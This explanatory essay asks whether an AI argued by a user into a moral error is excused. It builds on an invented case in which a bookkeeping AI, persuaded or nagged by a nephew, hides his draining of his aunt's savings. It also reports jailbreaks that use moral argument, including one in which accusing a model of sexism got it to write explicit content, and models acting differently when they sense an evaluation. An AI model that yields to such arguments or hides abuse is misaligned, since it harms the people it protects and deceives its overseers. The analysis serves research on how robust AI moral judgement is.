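# AI systems argued into moral errors by users, and whether manipulation excuses them

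## What it means to say an AI was argued into a moral error

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now do work in which a bad judgement can hurt someone, and their users can argue with them. Moral misclassification means judging a harmful act or situation to be acceptable despite having the facts that make it harmful, and users sometimes persuade models to make this mistake about serious harms. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far people are to blame for wrongs they committed after being manipulated, and the same question now arises for AI.

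In an invented case, an AI keeps an old woman's accounts and is instructed to report signs of financial abuse. Her nephew, who has access to the account, drains her savings over several months without her knowledge, which will leave her unable to pay for the care she needs. The AI can see all of this in the records. When it asks him about the withdrawals, he argues that a family's money belongs to the whole family and that reporting him would wrong them all, including his aunt. The AI files the withdrawals as family support and reports nothing.

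The story comes in four versions:

- A: the nephew believes his argument. His parents pooled their money with their relatives, and he thinks decent families do.
- B: he knows the argument is bad and uses it because he expects it to work.
- C: he tells the AI that his aunt agreed to the withdrawals. This is a lie, and the AI believes it.
- D: he offers the line about family money once and then repeats it, with no new reason, until the AI gives in.

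The lie in version C produces an error of fact, because the AI's filing would be more or less right if its beliefs about the facts were true. If the aunt really had agreed, the withdrawals would be gifts and could be entered as "family support", though any bookkeeper ought to question a gift that leaves an old woman unable to pay for care. In the other versions, the AI knows that she never agreed and what the loss will do to her, but it goes wrong about what those facts amount to, which is a moral error. Version D is an odd moral error, since the AI may still rate the withdrawals as abuse and merely stop acting on that judgement. Real conversations will often blur the line between factual and moral errors. For example, "She would have wanted me to have it" is partly a claim about the aunt's mind and partly moral pleading.

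The AI can read exactly the same words in versions A and B. The nephew is what differs, and that difference bears on whether he manipulated the AI. Manipulation is influence that people usually contrast with both coercion and rational persuasion.

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost any kind of text, including bad moral arguments. Further training rewards some answers and penalises others, which gives the model fairly stable dispositions, for instance to refuse certain requests or to flag fraud. These abilities and dispositions are stored in numerical weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The developer, or a company that has built a product on the model, separately writes standing instructions as text, such as the order to report abuse. The user adds messages,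 and the model computes its reply from all of this text together. The nephew's argument therefore leaves the weights unchanged and only adds to the text that contains the order to report abuse. The dispositions left by training determine how much the argument and the order each affect the reply. In a new conversation without his messages, the AI would have the same weights and would probably report him.

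### Excuses and their neighbours

Suppose the aunt's daughter discovers the empty account and blames the AI. A defender could offer a justification, which denies that the filing was wrong. If the nephew had threatened to hurt his aunt if anyone asked questions, keeping quiet until she was safe might have been right. Nothing like that happened here, and the family-money argument does not come close to justifying the filing.

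The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines an excuse as a consideration that blocks the attribution of blame to an agent who has acted wrongly. Futter's *Involuntary Consent* (2003) sorts excuses into force and ignorance, two categories that go back to Aristotle. Version C is a standard plea of ignorance, because the AI thought she had agreed. The plea fails if the AI should have checked with her first, since ignorance that is one's own fault is not normally an excuse.

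An exemption, unlike an excuse, means that the agent cannot be blamed for anything it does. The distinction comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes by Holton, lists Strawson's examples. Someone who was pushed or did not realise the harm has an excuse, while a child or a person with a mental illness, who was "scarcely an agent", is exempt. If the AI is exempt, it is exempt even when nobody has argued with it, and it needs an excuse no more than a calculator does. Anyone who says that the nephew's argument excuses the AI therefore concedes that the AI is the kind of thing that can be blamed.

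Mitigation lowers blame without removing it. A human bookkeeper who gave in to the nephew's nagging only after refusing nineteen times is still to blame, but probably less than one who agreed at once.

### Whether moral ignorance excuses

Nearly everyone accepts that ignorance of fact can excuse. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it to be sugar. If the mistake was not her fault, neither is the poisoning. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that false moral beliefs excuse in the same way. They argue that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. Nobody can choose beliefs at will, so she is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking an obvious question. If she did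 not realise that this earlier lapse was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for that ignorance too. Her blame must therefore trace back to an act she performed while fully aware that she ought to do otherwise, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. On Rosen's view, an ancient slaveholder who knows what slavery does to slaves is still blameless if he lives where nobody calls it wrong and thinks about morality as much as anyone around him.

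Harman thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from the cyanide case. Anne is blameless because she had no idea that she was poisoning anyone. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks that knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he believes slavery is permissible. She holds that people are morally obligated to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and that they can fail to meet this obligation even after long and careful thought. Nomy Arpaly offers one way to develop this view. She holds that a wrong act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what in fact matters morally, and that a person can care about these things without thinking about morality as such. Someone who sees that an act will ruin another person and is unmoved has shown how little he cares about that person, and his belief that the act is permissible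 may be another symptom of that indifference.

The nephew's argument convinces the AI in versions A and B, so the two views disagree about those cases. Harman can reject the plea that the AI was only following an argument that seemed sound, because she holds that falling for a seductive fallacy does not make a belief justified. Her reply depends on the claim that ordinary people who know the plain facts of what they are doing often have sufficient evidence that it is wrong, which she calls controversial and does not defend in the paper. She also accepts that some people may be to blame even for justified moral beliefs, and calls this bad luck in the sort of person their circumstances have made them. Rosen regards such blame as unfair, but his own view has a drawback too, since it excuses many people whom most of us would blame. Harman's examples include a father in the 1950s who has thought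 about morality as much as most people and saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughter's.

Rosen's view, oddly, excuses a convinced AI almost automatically. A human who reaches adulthood with bad moral beliefs has made years of choices, and at some point she may have knowingly refused to face a question. The AI has hardly any such past, because the developer chose its training and it formed its false belief about the aunt's money only minutes ago. Unless it knowingly skipped a check during the conversation, its error can't be traced to an earlier failure for which it is to blame.

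The excuse is weaker if the argument leaves the AI in doubt. Harman describes a second poisoner, Alice, who thinks the spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide and stirs it in anyway. She is plainly to blame. Rosen later conceded this about factual doubt, and Harman argues that the same is true of doubt about right and wrong. If the AI in version D still judges that it ought to report the nephew but files the withdrawals as support, it has acted against its own moral judgment, which is the only thing Rosen and Zimmerman count as blameworthy in its own right.

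The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that part of the disagreement comes from two ideas of responsibility, accountability and attributability. The difference matters a good deal for AI. Rosen and Zimmerman have accountability in mind. They ask whether one could reasonably have expected better of the agent, because that seems to settle whether the agent deserves harsh treatment. Harman and Arpaly are closer to attributability, which concerns what an act reveals about the agent.

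### Whether an AI can be to blame at all

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some present and near-future systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. Their central example compares two taxi drivers. Travis, a human who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. He cannot steer round the man, stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he drives over him. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, reasons the same way and does the same thing. Travis is to blame because the man's life means nothing to him. If it means nothing to Tesber either, Tesber seems to be to blame as well, unless "means nothing to" is only a figure of speech when applied to a machine.

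To show that it is more than that, they borrow a definition of blame from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this definition, an agent is to blame for an act if it acted because it desired something bad for its own sake, or because it did not desire something good for its own sake. Whether a machine can have desires depends on the theory of desire. On the standard view, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring a thing about, and Tesber has such a disposition towards profit. On the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder favour, to desire a thing is to have a learning system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, fits that description. On theories that tie desire to feeling, the question remains open.

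The missing desire must also explain the killing, and a missing thing explains an outcome only if it could easily have been present. For example, crops can fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens didn't make every creature immortal. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill. Nobody could easily have given a toddler or a dog that desire, so the argument doesn't imply that they are to blame.

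The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä object that no robot is responsible for anything, because engineers install its goals, which makes it like a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that how an agent acquired a trait doesn't change what the trait is. If evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless and he ran a man over, he would still be ruthless, and so would his act. Punishing him might be unfair, but they make no claim about punishment. They defend only the kind of blame that involves judging the agent negatively and disapproving of what it did.

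The bookkeeping AI is harder to fit into this scheme than the taxi. Tesber has no concern for human life, whereas the AI would have reported the nephew if he had kept silent, so training seems to have given it something that works like concern for its client. Altehenger and colleagues allow that a desire has to be strong enough to make a difference, and one could say that the AI's concern was too weak to withstand a poor argument, or that it was as strong as ever but the argument directed it toward the wrong people. The reward theory raises a separate difficulty, because a language model's learning signals belong to its training, and it is unclear whether a model in use, with its weights fixed, still desires anything in that sense. Altehenger and colleagues' argument probably still holds on the dispositional theory, but with less support than it has for a taxi that keeps learning.

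Opponents can accept that AI systems act but deny that they are responsible for what they do. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) describe a minimal kind of agency that requires only states that represent the world, states that set goals, and an ability to act on both together. Toddlers and many animals meet this standard. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility also requires commitments and an agent that attributes its actions to itself, whereas a language model only maps inputs to outputs probabilistically, in ways it learned from data. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that language models can track norms to a high degree but cannot own a commitment or be accountable for it at all. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* objects on practical grounds that a language model cannot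 make amends or suffer a penalty, and does not continue to exist as one coherent thing. For example, the model that misfiled the aunt's withdrawals may be running thousands of other conversations at that moment, none of them involving the nephew.

Some of this is compatible with Altehenger, Menges and Schulte's view. Leighton denies that language models are accountable, but a system's acts could reveal something bad about it even if it is not accountable. Keshet's position does conflict with theirs, because it treats the apparent meaning of a model's states as borrowed from people, which would leave the model with no real desires for an act to express. The point about probabilistic mappings does not establish this by itself, since a complete description of a brain as firing neurons would not show that its owner wants nothing. The conclusion depends on the claim about borrowed meaning, which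 philosophers of mind have debated for decades without settling. A lack of consciousness may not rule out blame either. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a system could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. The thin kind of blame looks defensible for some systems, but there is much less support for blame that implies deserved suffering or punishment.

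A reader who thinks that no present AI can be to blame will say that exemption settles the bookkeeping case. Wasserziehr also warns, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for the companies behind it to dodge responsibility, though Altehenger, Menges and Schulte point out that their view leaves room to blame designers and users too. Whether the AI was argued into a moral error still matters to such a reader, because a developer who wants to prevent the misfiling has to know what kind of failure it was. A rule that the AI must confirm consent with the account holder would stop the lie in version C, but it would do nothing in version A, where the AI already knows that she never agreed and has misjudged a moral argument. In version D, the AI needs to keep to its answer when nobody has given it a reason to change.

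Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI can be accountable once it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and that we can find out empirically whether it has them. If that is right, the exemption could stop applying to some future model, and people would then need a view about which excuses are open to it. A reader who thinks the exemption still holds can ask whether what the nephew said would excuse an agent with this AI's knowledge and abilities if that agent were open to blame.

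## Finding out what the argument changed

Anyone who says that the nephew's argument excuses the AI assumes that the argument gave it a false moral judgement. On this account, the AI judged the withdrawals to be abuse until he made his case, and then judged them to be family support. The false entry in the accounts does not establish this change, because the AI could have written it while still judging the withdrawals to be abuse, or without ever having had a settled judgement.

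"Judgement" can have a modest meaning here. A model judges the withdrawals to be abuse if it would call them abuse in response to nearly every version of the question that keeps the morally relevant facts the same. A hypothetical investigator could ask the AI the question a hundred times before the nephew's argument and a hundred times after it.

In the simplest case, the AI answers "abuse" 98 times before the argument and 3 times after it, and files accordingly, so its judgement has changed. The plea of moral ignorance then has some basis, though it still fails if Harman is right that such ignorance does not excuse. The change lasts only as long as the conversation, but that does not defeat the plea. A person who accepts a bad argument at noon and acts on it an hour later is mistaken when she acts, even if she would see through it by the next morning.

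Suppose instead that the AI still answers "abuse" 90 times after the argument but files the withdrawals as support anyway. The argument did not change its judgement, and something else overrode it, perhaps a trained tendency to go along with users. This resembles weakness of will more than ignorance, and even Rosen and Zimmerman consider weakness of will blameworthy. A defender would have to argue instead that the pressure was too strong for the AI to resist. That claim needs its own evidence, such as how often the same AI gives in to the same pressure.

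There may also have been no stable judgement to change. Before the nephew has argued anything, the AI might answer "abuse" 60 times, and that number might swing between 30 and 90 depending on the order in which the investigator presents the records. His argument then had about as much effect as a change of wording could have had, and it would be misleading to say that he made the AI ignorant of something it had known. The main failure came earlier, when someone put an AI with no settled view of financial abuse in charge of an old woman's accounts. If the AI is this unsteady about serious harm in general, it starts to look exempt from blame, because its acts show very little about what it cares about.

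### How steady moral verdicts are

The most detailed measurements come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all now old) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also decline to decide. Another model then rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways designed to preserve the conflict. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one preserved it. In a separate test on 100 unaltered dilemmas, the researchers changed only how they asked the question.

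| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model disagreed with itself) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| One added line of persuasion | 10.8% |
| The narration (first or third person, without the forum's jargon) | 24.3% |
| The model explains before its verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved from the user's message to the standing instructions | 22.5% |
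| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again did, while a new narration changed about three times as many. Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest only changed how blame was distributed.

The 55% figure is probably too high. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Human annotators who sorted a sample by hand agreed with each other only 66% of the time. But they agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the narrator was implicated, and the models' shift on that question was large. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when told to give a verdict, and in 9.2% when given only the story. People who tell a chatbot about their own conduct seldom ask for a formal verdict, so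 the 9.2% figure is closer to everyday use. The bookkeeping AI is in a better position because its order to report abuse calls for a verdict.

How often a model's verdict changed depended on whom it had first blamed. Across all the rewrites, verdicts changed only 8.9% of the time when the model had blamed the other party, and 54.0% of the time when it had blamed no one. Verdicts against the narrator fell in between, changing 42.3% of the time with a new narration but about 9% of the time with a line of persuasion. These results are somewhat reassuring about the nephew's case because it has a clear culprit, but that culprit is also the narrator.

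The added persuasive lines sometimes backfired. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Over the whole set, such self-justification slightly increased the blame on the narrator. But a bare claim of innocence gives no reason for a different verdict, so these results are weak evidence of what a worked-out argument would do.

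Models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. They often rechecked their conclusions, but verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas that prompted the most rechecking, probably because those were the hardest.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, emotional but irrelevant stories before moral choices. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In 687 of the scenarios, one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In these clear cases, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, less likely to choose the right option, by over 30% on average.

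That was the largest effect in the study, and most of it had little to do with how unpleasant the stories were. Any story made this model behave worse, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over 10%. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four models, often shifted too little for the researchers to rule out chance. Irrelevant pictures, which they tried on two small models, moved the average by less than 2%.

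Shaw and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant context, but this did not reliably help and made some models more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before answering did reduce the effect. One model, Qwen3-4B, wrote out reasoning about what a person in a bad mood would be likely to do, which suggests one source of the problem. A model that answers moral questions by predicting what people would do may not be making a moral judgement at all.

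Unlike those two studies, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested models' responses to argument, on a small scale. The researchers had models reason about moral problems in four steps, and another model scored how far each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantian duty. From two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they picked 20 chains of reasoning that stayed with one dominant theory and 20 that switched, and challenged each with three kinds of persuasion. They counted a flip whenever the model reported that its judgement had changed, even if it had only modified its answer.

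Appeals to authority produced flips in 19 of the 20 steady chains and all 20 of the switching ones. Emotional appeals produced 14 and 17, and arguments from good consequences produced 8 and 16, the only large difference between the two groups. Consistent reasoning therefore seems to give some protection against an argument, but almost none against a claim that an authority disagrees. Samples of 20 are too small to show much more. In another experiment, models that reasoned step by step were right more often when they could mix theories than when they had to keep to one, so switching between theories is not a defect in itself.

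The verdicts that changed most were about quarrels in which blame was shared or absent, and the dramatic failures in clear cases came from a model far smaller than any a sensible company would use to manage someone's savings. The results therefore don't show that a strong current model would lack a stable view on whether draining someone's account is wrong, but they do mean that a single verdict is poor evidence that a model has a stable view.

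### Moral argument and refusals

Jailbreak research adds evidence about serious harms. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and some jailbreaks consist largely of moral argument. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) found that compliance after moral argument ranged from 14% to 87% across the models tested. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, October 2026) reported that five models complied at high rates when harmful requests were presented as virtuous.

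These rates measure how often a model did what the user asked, which it can do whether or not its judgement has changed. Refusals are also ambiguous, because they may come from a trained reflex that involves little moral judgement. Still, if some models mostly resist moral argument, then giving in is not inevitable for language models, and a developer whose model gives in easily cannot blame the technology itself.

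The older Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 wrote explicit sexual content after a user called their caution sexist, according to Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 report by the news site TechCrunch. In one test, Opus 4.6 conceded that it had held two characters to different standards. The newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 withstood this approach.

Developers' own reports also suggest that newer models are harder to sway. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, Anthropic reported that the model resisted misuse better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and was markedly less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It did slightly worse in a few respects, including susceptibility to harmful standing instructions, and was less aligned overall than the company's more capable recent models. These measures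 are broad, and sycophancy includes flattery and giving way on plain facts, so a better score does not necessarily mean that a model resists bad moral arguments better.

Refusals by the newest models can be harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If it declines such a task, the safeguards may be the cause, and the refusal is then weak evidence of what the model judged.

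### Asking again in a fresh conversation

An investigator can start a new conversation with the same weights, standing instructions and records, leave out the nephew's argument, and see what the AI does with the withdrawals. This shows how the AI was disposed to act before it heard the argument, a test that would be impossible with a human suspect.

She should ask more than once. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put a sample of their dilemmas to each model 15 times and measured how far the answers spread with a quantity called normalised entropy:

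NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers that gave a particular verdict, and the sum runs over the five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five. A model that gives the same verdict in 14 of 15 answers scores about 0.15, which is close to DeepSeek V3's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. Verdicts with higher scores were more likely to change when the dilemma was rewritten. At a score of 0.05, the predicted chance of a change was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. At 0.4, the score for a ten-to-five split, it was 35% to 55%. If the bookkeeping AI splits ten to five before the nephew has argued anything, it is hard to claim that he talked it out of a judgement.

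The investigator has to leave the standing instructions where they were, since moving them can change a verdict without any argument. She also needs a comparison in which the nephew's argument is replaced with irrelevant text of about the same length, such as a few paragraphs about a picnic. Llama-3.2-3B did worse after any story at all, so with a model like it, a simple before-and-after test would lead her to credit the nephew's reasoning with an effect that the irrelevant text might also have had.

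The AI may also notice that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that the model took an audit for a test and acted on that. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that reports the nephew when an investigator is plainly watching might have treated him more leniently in ordinary use.

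Even a perfect version of this test can't distinguish an AI whose judgement changed from one whose judgement was overridden by something else, because both will call the withdrawals abuse in a fresh conversation. To tell them apart, the investigator has to return to the conversation in which the AI went wrong. She can copy it up to the moment before the filing and end each copy with a different question, without any question affecting the other copies. If the AI files the withdrawals as support in most copies where it does the filing, but calls them abuse in most where she asks only for an assessment, its judgement probably survived. The test is also less obvious to the AI, because nearly all the text is the same as it was the first time.

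### Asking about someone else

In some of the copies, she can ask about a stranger who did to his aunt exactly what the nephew did. The AI has no reason to please the stranger, so its verdict on him may be closer to what it thinks of the act.

Retelling a dilemma in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, more than any other rewrite, so a different verdict on the stranger could come from the retelling. Asking about both men, with and without the argument, separates the two effects. For example, without the argument the AI might condemn the nephew 95 times in 100 and the stranger 80 times. With it, the AI might condemn the nephew 10 times and the stranger 70 times. The initial 15-point gap would come from the retelling, and the argument would have lowered the count by 85 for the nephew but only 10 for the stranger.

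An AI with those results has made an exception for the man it is talking to. It has not adopted the principle that a family's money belongs to the whole family, because that principle would cover the stranger too. It could have a reason for the exception, such as his parents' habit of pooling their money, so the test should give the stranger the same history. If the AI still judges the two cases differently, the most likely explanation is that it was going along with its user, which is a poor basis for excusing it on grounds of ignorance.

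The investigator can also swap the roles. If a family's money belongs to all its members, the aunt may empty her nephew's account without telling him. An AI that had accepted his argument should classify that as family support too. If it reports her, it probably never accepted the argument as a general truth.

### Reading internal signals

A language model computes each piece of its reply in a series of stages called layers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the numbers at a given layer represent some feature of the text, such as harm. In principle, a probe could show whether the AI still represented the withdrawals as abuse while filing them as support.

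In two small open models, Chua and colleagues found a signal of harm in the early layers that later layers suppressed. This is what one would expect if the AI acted against its judgement, but also if it revised that judgement. The signal was tied to the models' tendency to refuse, which is not the same as a verdict that something is wrong, and a first alarm can fade for good reasons. For example, the word "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might set off an alarm, and suppressing it in later layers would be correct.

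Probes are also still fairly imprecise, and what they detect doesn't always drive the answer. Huang and colleagues trained probes to identify which ethical theories a step of reasoning drew on, and by their measure these had 17% to 22% less error than a guess based only on which step it was. They then pushed both models' internal states in a direction associated with sticking to one theory, to see whether this would affect the reasoning. The link between consistency and accuracy grew stronger in one model and disappeared in the other.

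To get a convincing reading in the nephew's case, investigators would need a probe for financial abuse that someone had already trained and checked on clear cases. They would also need access to the model's internal states, which only the developer has for most commercial models. The aunt's daughter could ask the AI questions, but she would have to rely on the developer for a probe reading.

### The AI's own account

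Asking the AI whether the nephew convinced it is the easiest check, but the answer is weak evidence. "You have convinced me" is a natural continuation of a long argument full of concessions, and training that rewards pleasing the user makes that reply more likely. The AI can say it whether or not it would give a different verdict on the stranger.

Huang and colleagues counted a flip when a model reported that its judgement had changed, so the 39 flips out of 40 under appeals to authority could reflect real changes of judgement or just a readiness to report them. The same doubt applies to Opus 4.6's concession that it had used a double standard, because a user was pressing it to admit this.

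Asking the model for a fuller explanation does not help much in finding out what the argument changed. Earlier research cited by Huang and colleagues found that the reasoning a model writes out is often a rationalisation of its answer. A confident tone does not help much either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in their models' explanations and found that the language became more confident when the dilemma was in the third person, which was also the change that altered the most verdicts.

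The AI's statements deserve more weight when they contradict what the user has been arguing. For example, it might write that it still considers the withdrawals abuse, and then file them as support. A habit of agreeing with the user would not explain that admission, so anyone defending the AI on grounds of moral ignorance would need another explanation for it.

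## Telling manipulation from honest argument

Even if the investigator finds that the nephew's argument changed the AI's judgement, the nephew may not have manipulated it, because honest argument can change moral judgements too. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) describes a charity worker, Rick, who asks Valerie for a donation by pointing out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need. Rick uses rational persuasion. A robber who demands her money or her life uses coercion. Manipulation is supposed to differ from both, but philosophers disagree about how.

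The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. They include exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making someone feel guilty or doubt their own judgement, and nagging them until they give in. The nephew uses everyday tactics like these. Writers on free will often use "manipulation" for something more drastic, such as the brainwashing and neural control in cases by Alfred Mele and Derk Pereboom.

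### Influence that bypasses reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses the listener's reasoning is too strict, because nagging and guilt trips would not count. The definition is a natural one, since rational persuasion works through that reasoning. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without any thought would be a clear case, if such adverts worked. By this definition the nephew manipulates nobody, because in versions A and B he gives the AI an argument and it reasons its way to a bad verdict, and in version D he repeats himself openly.

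It is also hard to say what would bypass reasoning in a language model, because everything a user writes goes through the same computation. The irrelevant stories in Shaw and colleagues' experiments come closest, since a story about a picnic gives no reason for or against helping the victim of a hit-and-run.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version of the idea, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. Version B might qualify, because the nephew hides that he doesn't believe his own argument. Version D would not, and neither would most guilt trips. Klenk also objects, in *(Online) Manipulation*, that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a manipulative sales pitch would stop being manipulation when the buyer saw through it, even though the salesman had done the same thing. Klenk thinks the answer should depend on what the influencer does, not on how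 alert the target is.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further and rejects every view on which manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. His argument proceeds by counterexample:

- A candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He relies on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them. Manipulation therefore need not bypass reason.
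- A doctor wants a very ill patient of ninety to turn down a treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients die, and avoids saying that 90% survive. He exploits a bias she already has, so manipulation need not actively interfere with anyone's reasoning.
- James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. James gives him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. Given what Jacques already believed, his reasoning worked as it should.
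- Candidate Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions but cannot win on that. She adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well. Even if those policies are the right ones, so that her voters act on good reasons, she has manipulated them.

Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. Manipulators care whether a reason will have the effect they want, and good reasons often will.

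A defender of the older view could reply that Green hid how much emissions mattered to her, which her voters would have wanted to know. That seems right, but it moves the fault from her arguments or the voters' reasoning to what she concealed about herself. Gorin's examples also matter for excuses, because if someone can manipulate an agent into doing the right thing for good reasons, then manipulation alone does not show that the agent's thinking went wrong.

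### Trickery

The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, widens this to cover desires and emotions. On this account, a belief should be true and relevant, a desire should follow the person's own view of what she has most reason to do, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by feeding him misleading evidence and inflaming his jealousy.

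Version B fits this account exactly. Version C fits too, because Noggle treats lying as one form of manipulation, though not everyone would. Todd discusses a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk. Todd suggests that they would feel duped but probably not manipulated, since the man relied only on their ordinary trust in what strangers tell them.

Whether the nephew in version A manipulates the AI depends on whose ideals count. Noggle uses the influencer's own, partly because lying also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is mistaken but not lying. He also argues that a rule against manipulation would make little sense if people couldn't tell whether they were breaking it. He accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though the racist may be doing something worse than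 a person who only pretends to hold those views. The nephew believes what he says, so on Noggle's view he doesn't manipulate the AI either.

Some philosophers apply an objective standard, under which a user manipulates an AI if his argument is in fact bad, even if he believes it. By that standard, everyone who honestly argues for a mistaken moral view would be a manipulator, which seems to stretch the word too far.

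### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that the trickery account mistakes a side effect for the manipulator's aim. The nephew in version B wants the entry to read "family support". He doesn't particularly want the AI to believe something false, and a true argument would have suited him just as well if one had been available.

By Klenk's definition, a person acts manipulatively if he tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons there are for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care.

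Version B counts as manipulation on this account, and version D probably does too, since a user who keeps repeating a line that has already failed seems to want the AI's compliance more than its understanding. Whether version A counts depends on the nephew's motive, which the story leaves open. If he argues because he wants the AI to see what he sees, he is like Rick the charity worker. But he might believe his argument and still be ready to say anything to avoid being reported, which would make him both sincere and manipulative. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly holds that recklessness about how one gets one's way is enough for manipulation, and that a manipulator need not be aware of what he is doing. This seems right, since people often believe whatever suits them, and the nephew himself may not know which of the two he is.

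Klenk notes that his definition covers acting manipulatively but does not explain what it is to be manipulated. Excusing the AI on the grounds that it was manipulated requires that explanation.

### Pressure

Nagging best fits accounts that treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most philosophers who describe such pressure regard it as only one kind of manipulation. Version D uses this kind of pressure, but Versions A and B do not, unless the claim that reporting the nephew would wrong the whole family works as a guilt trip.

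In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own judgement. If the AI in version D still rates the withdrawals as abuse, this newer account treats the nagging as manipulation because it made the AI act from weakness of will. Even Rosen and Zimmerman do not excuse weakness of will, so version D would be a clear case of manipulation but a poor one for the AI's defenders to excuse as moral ignorance.

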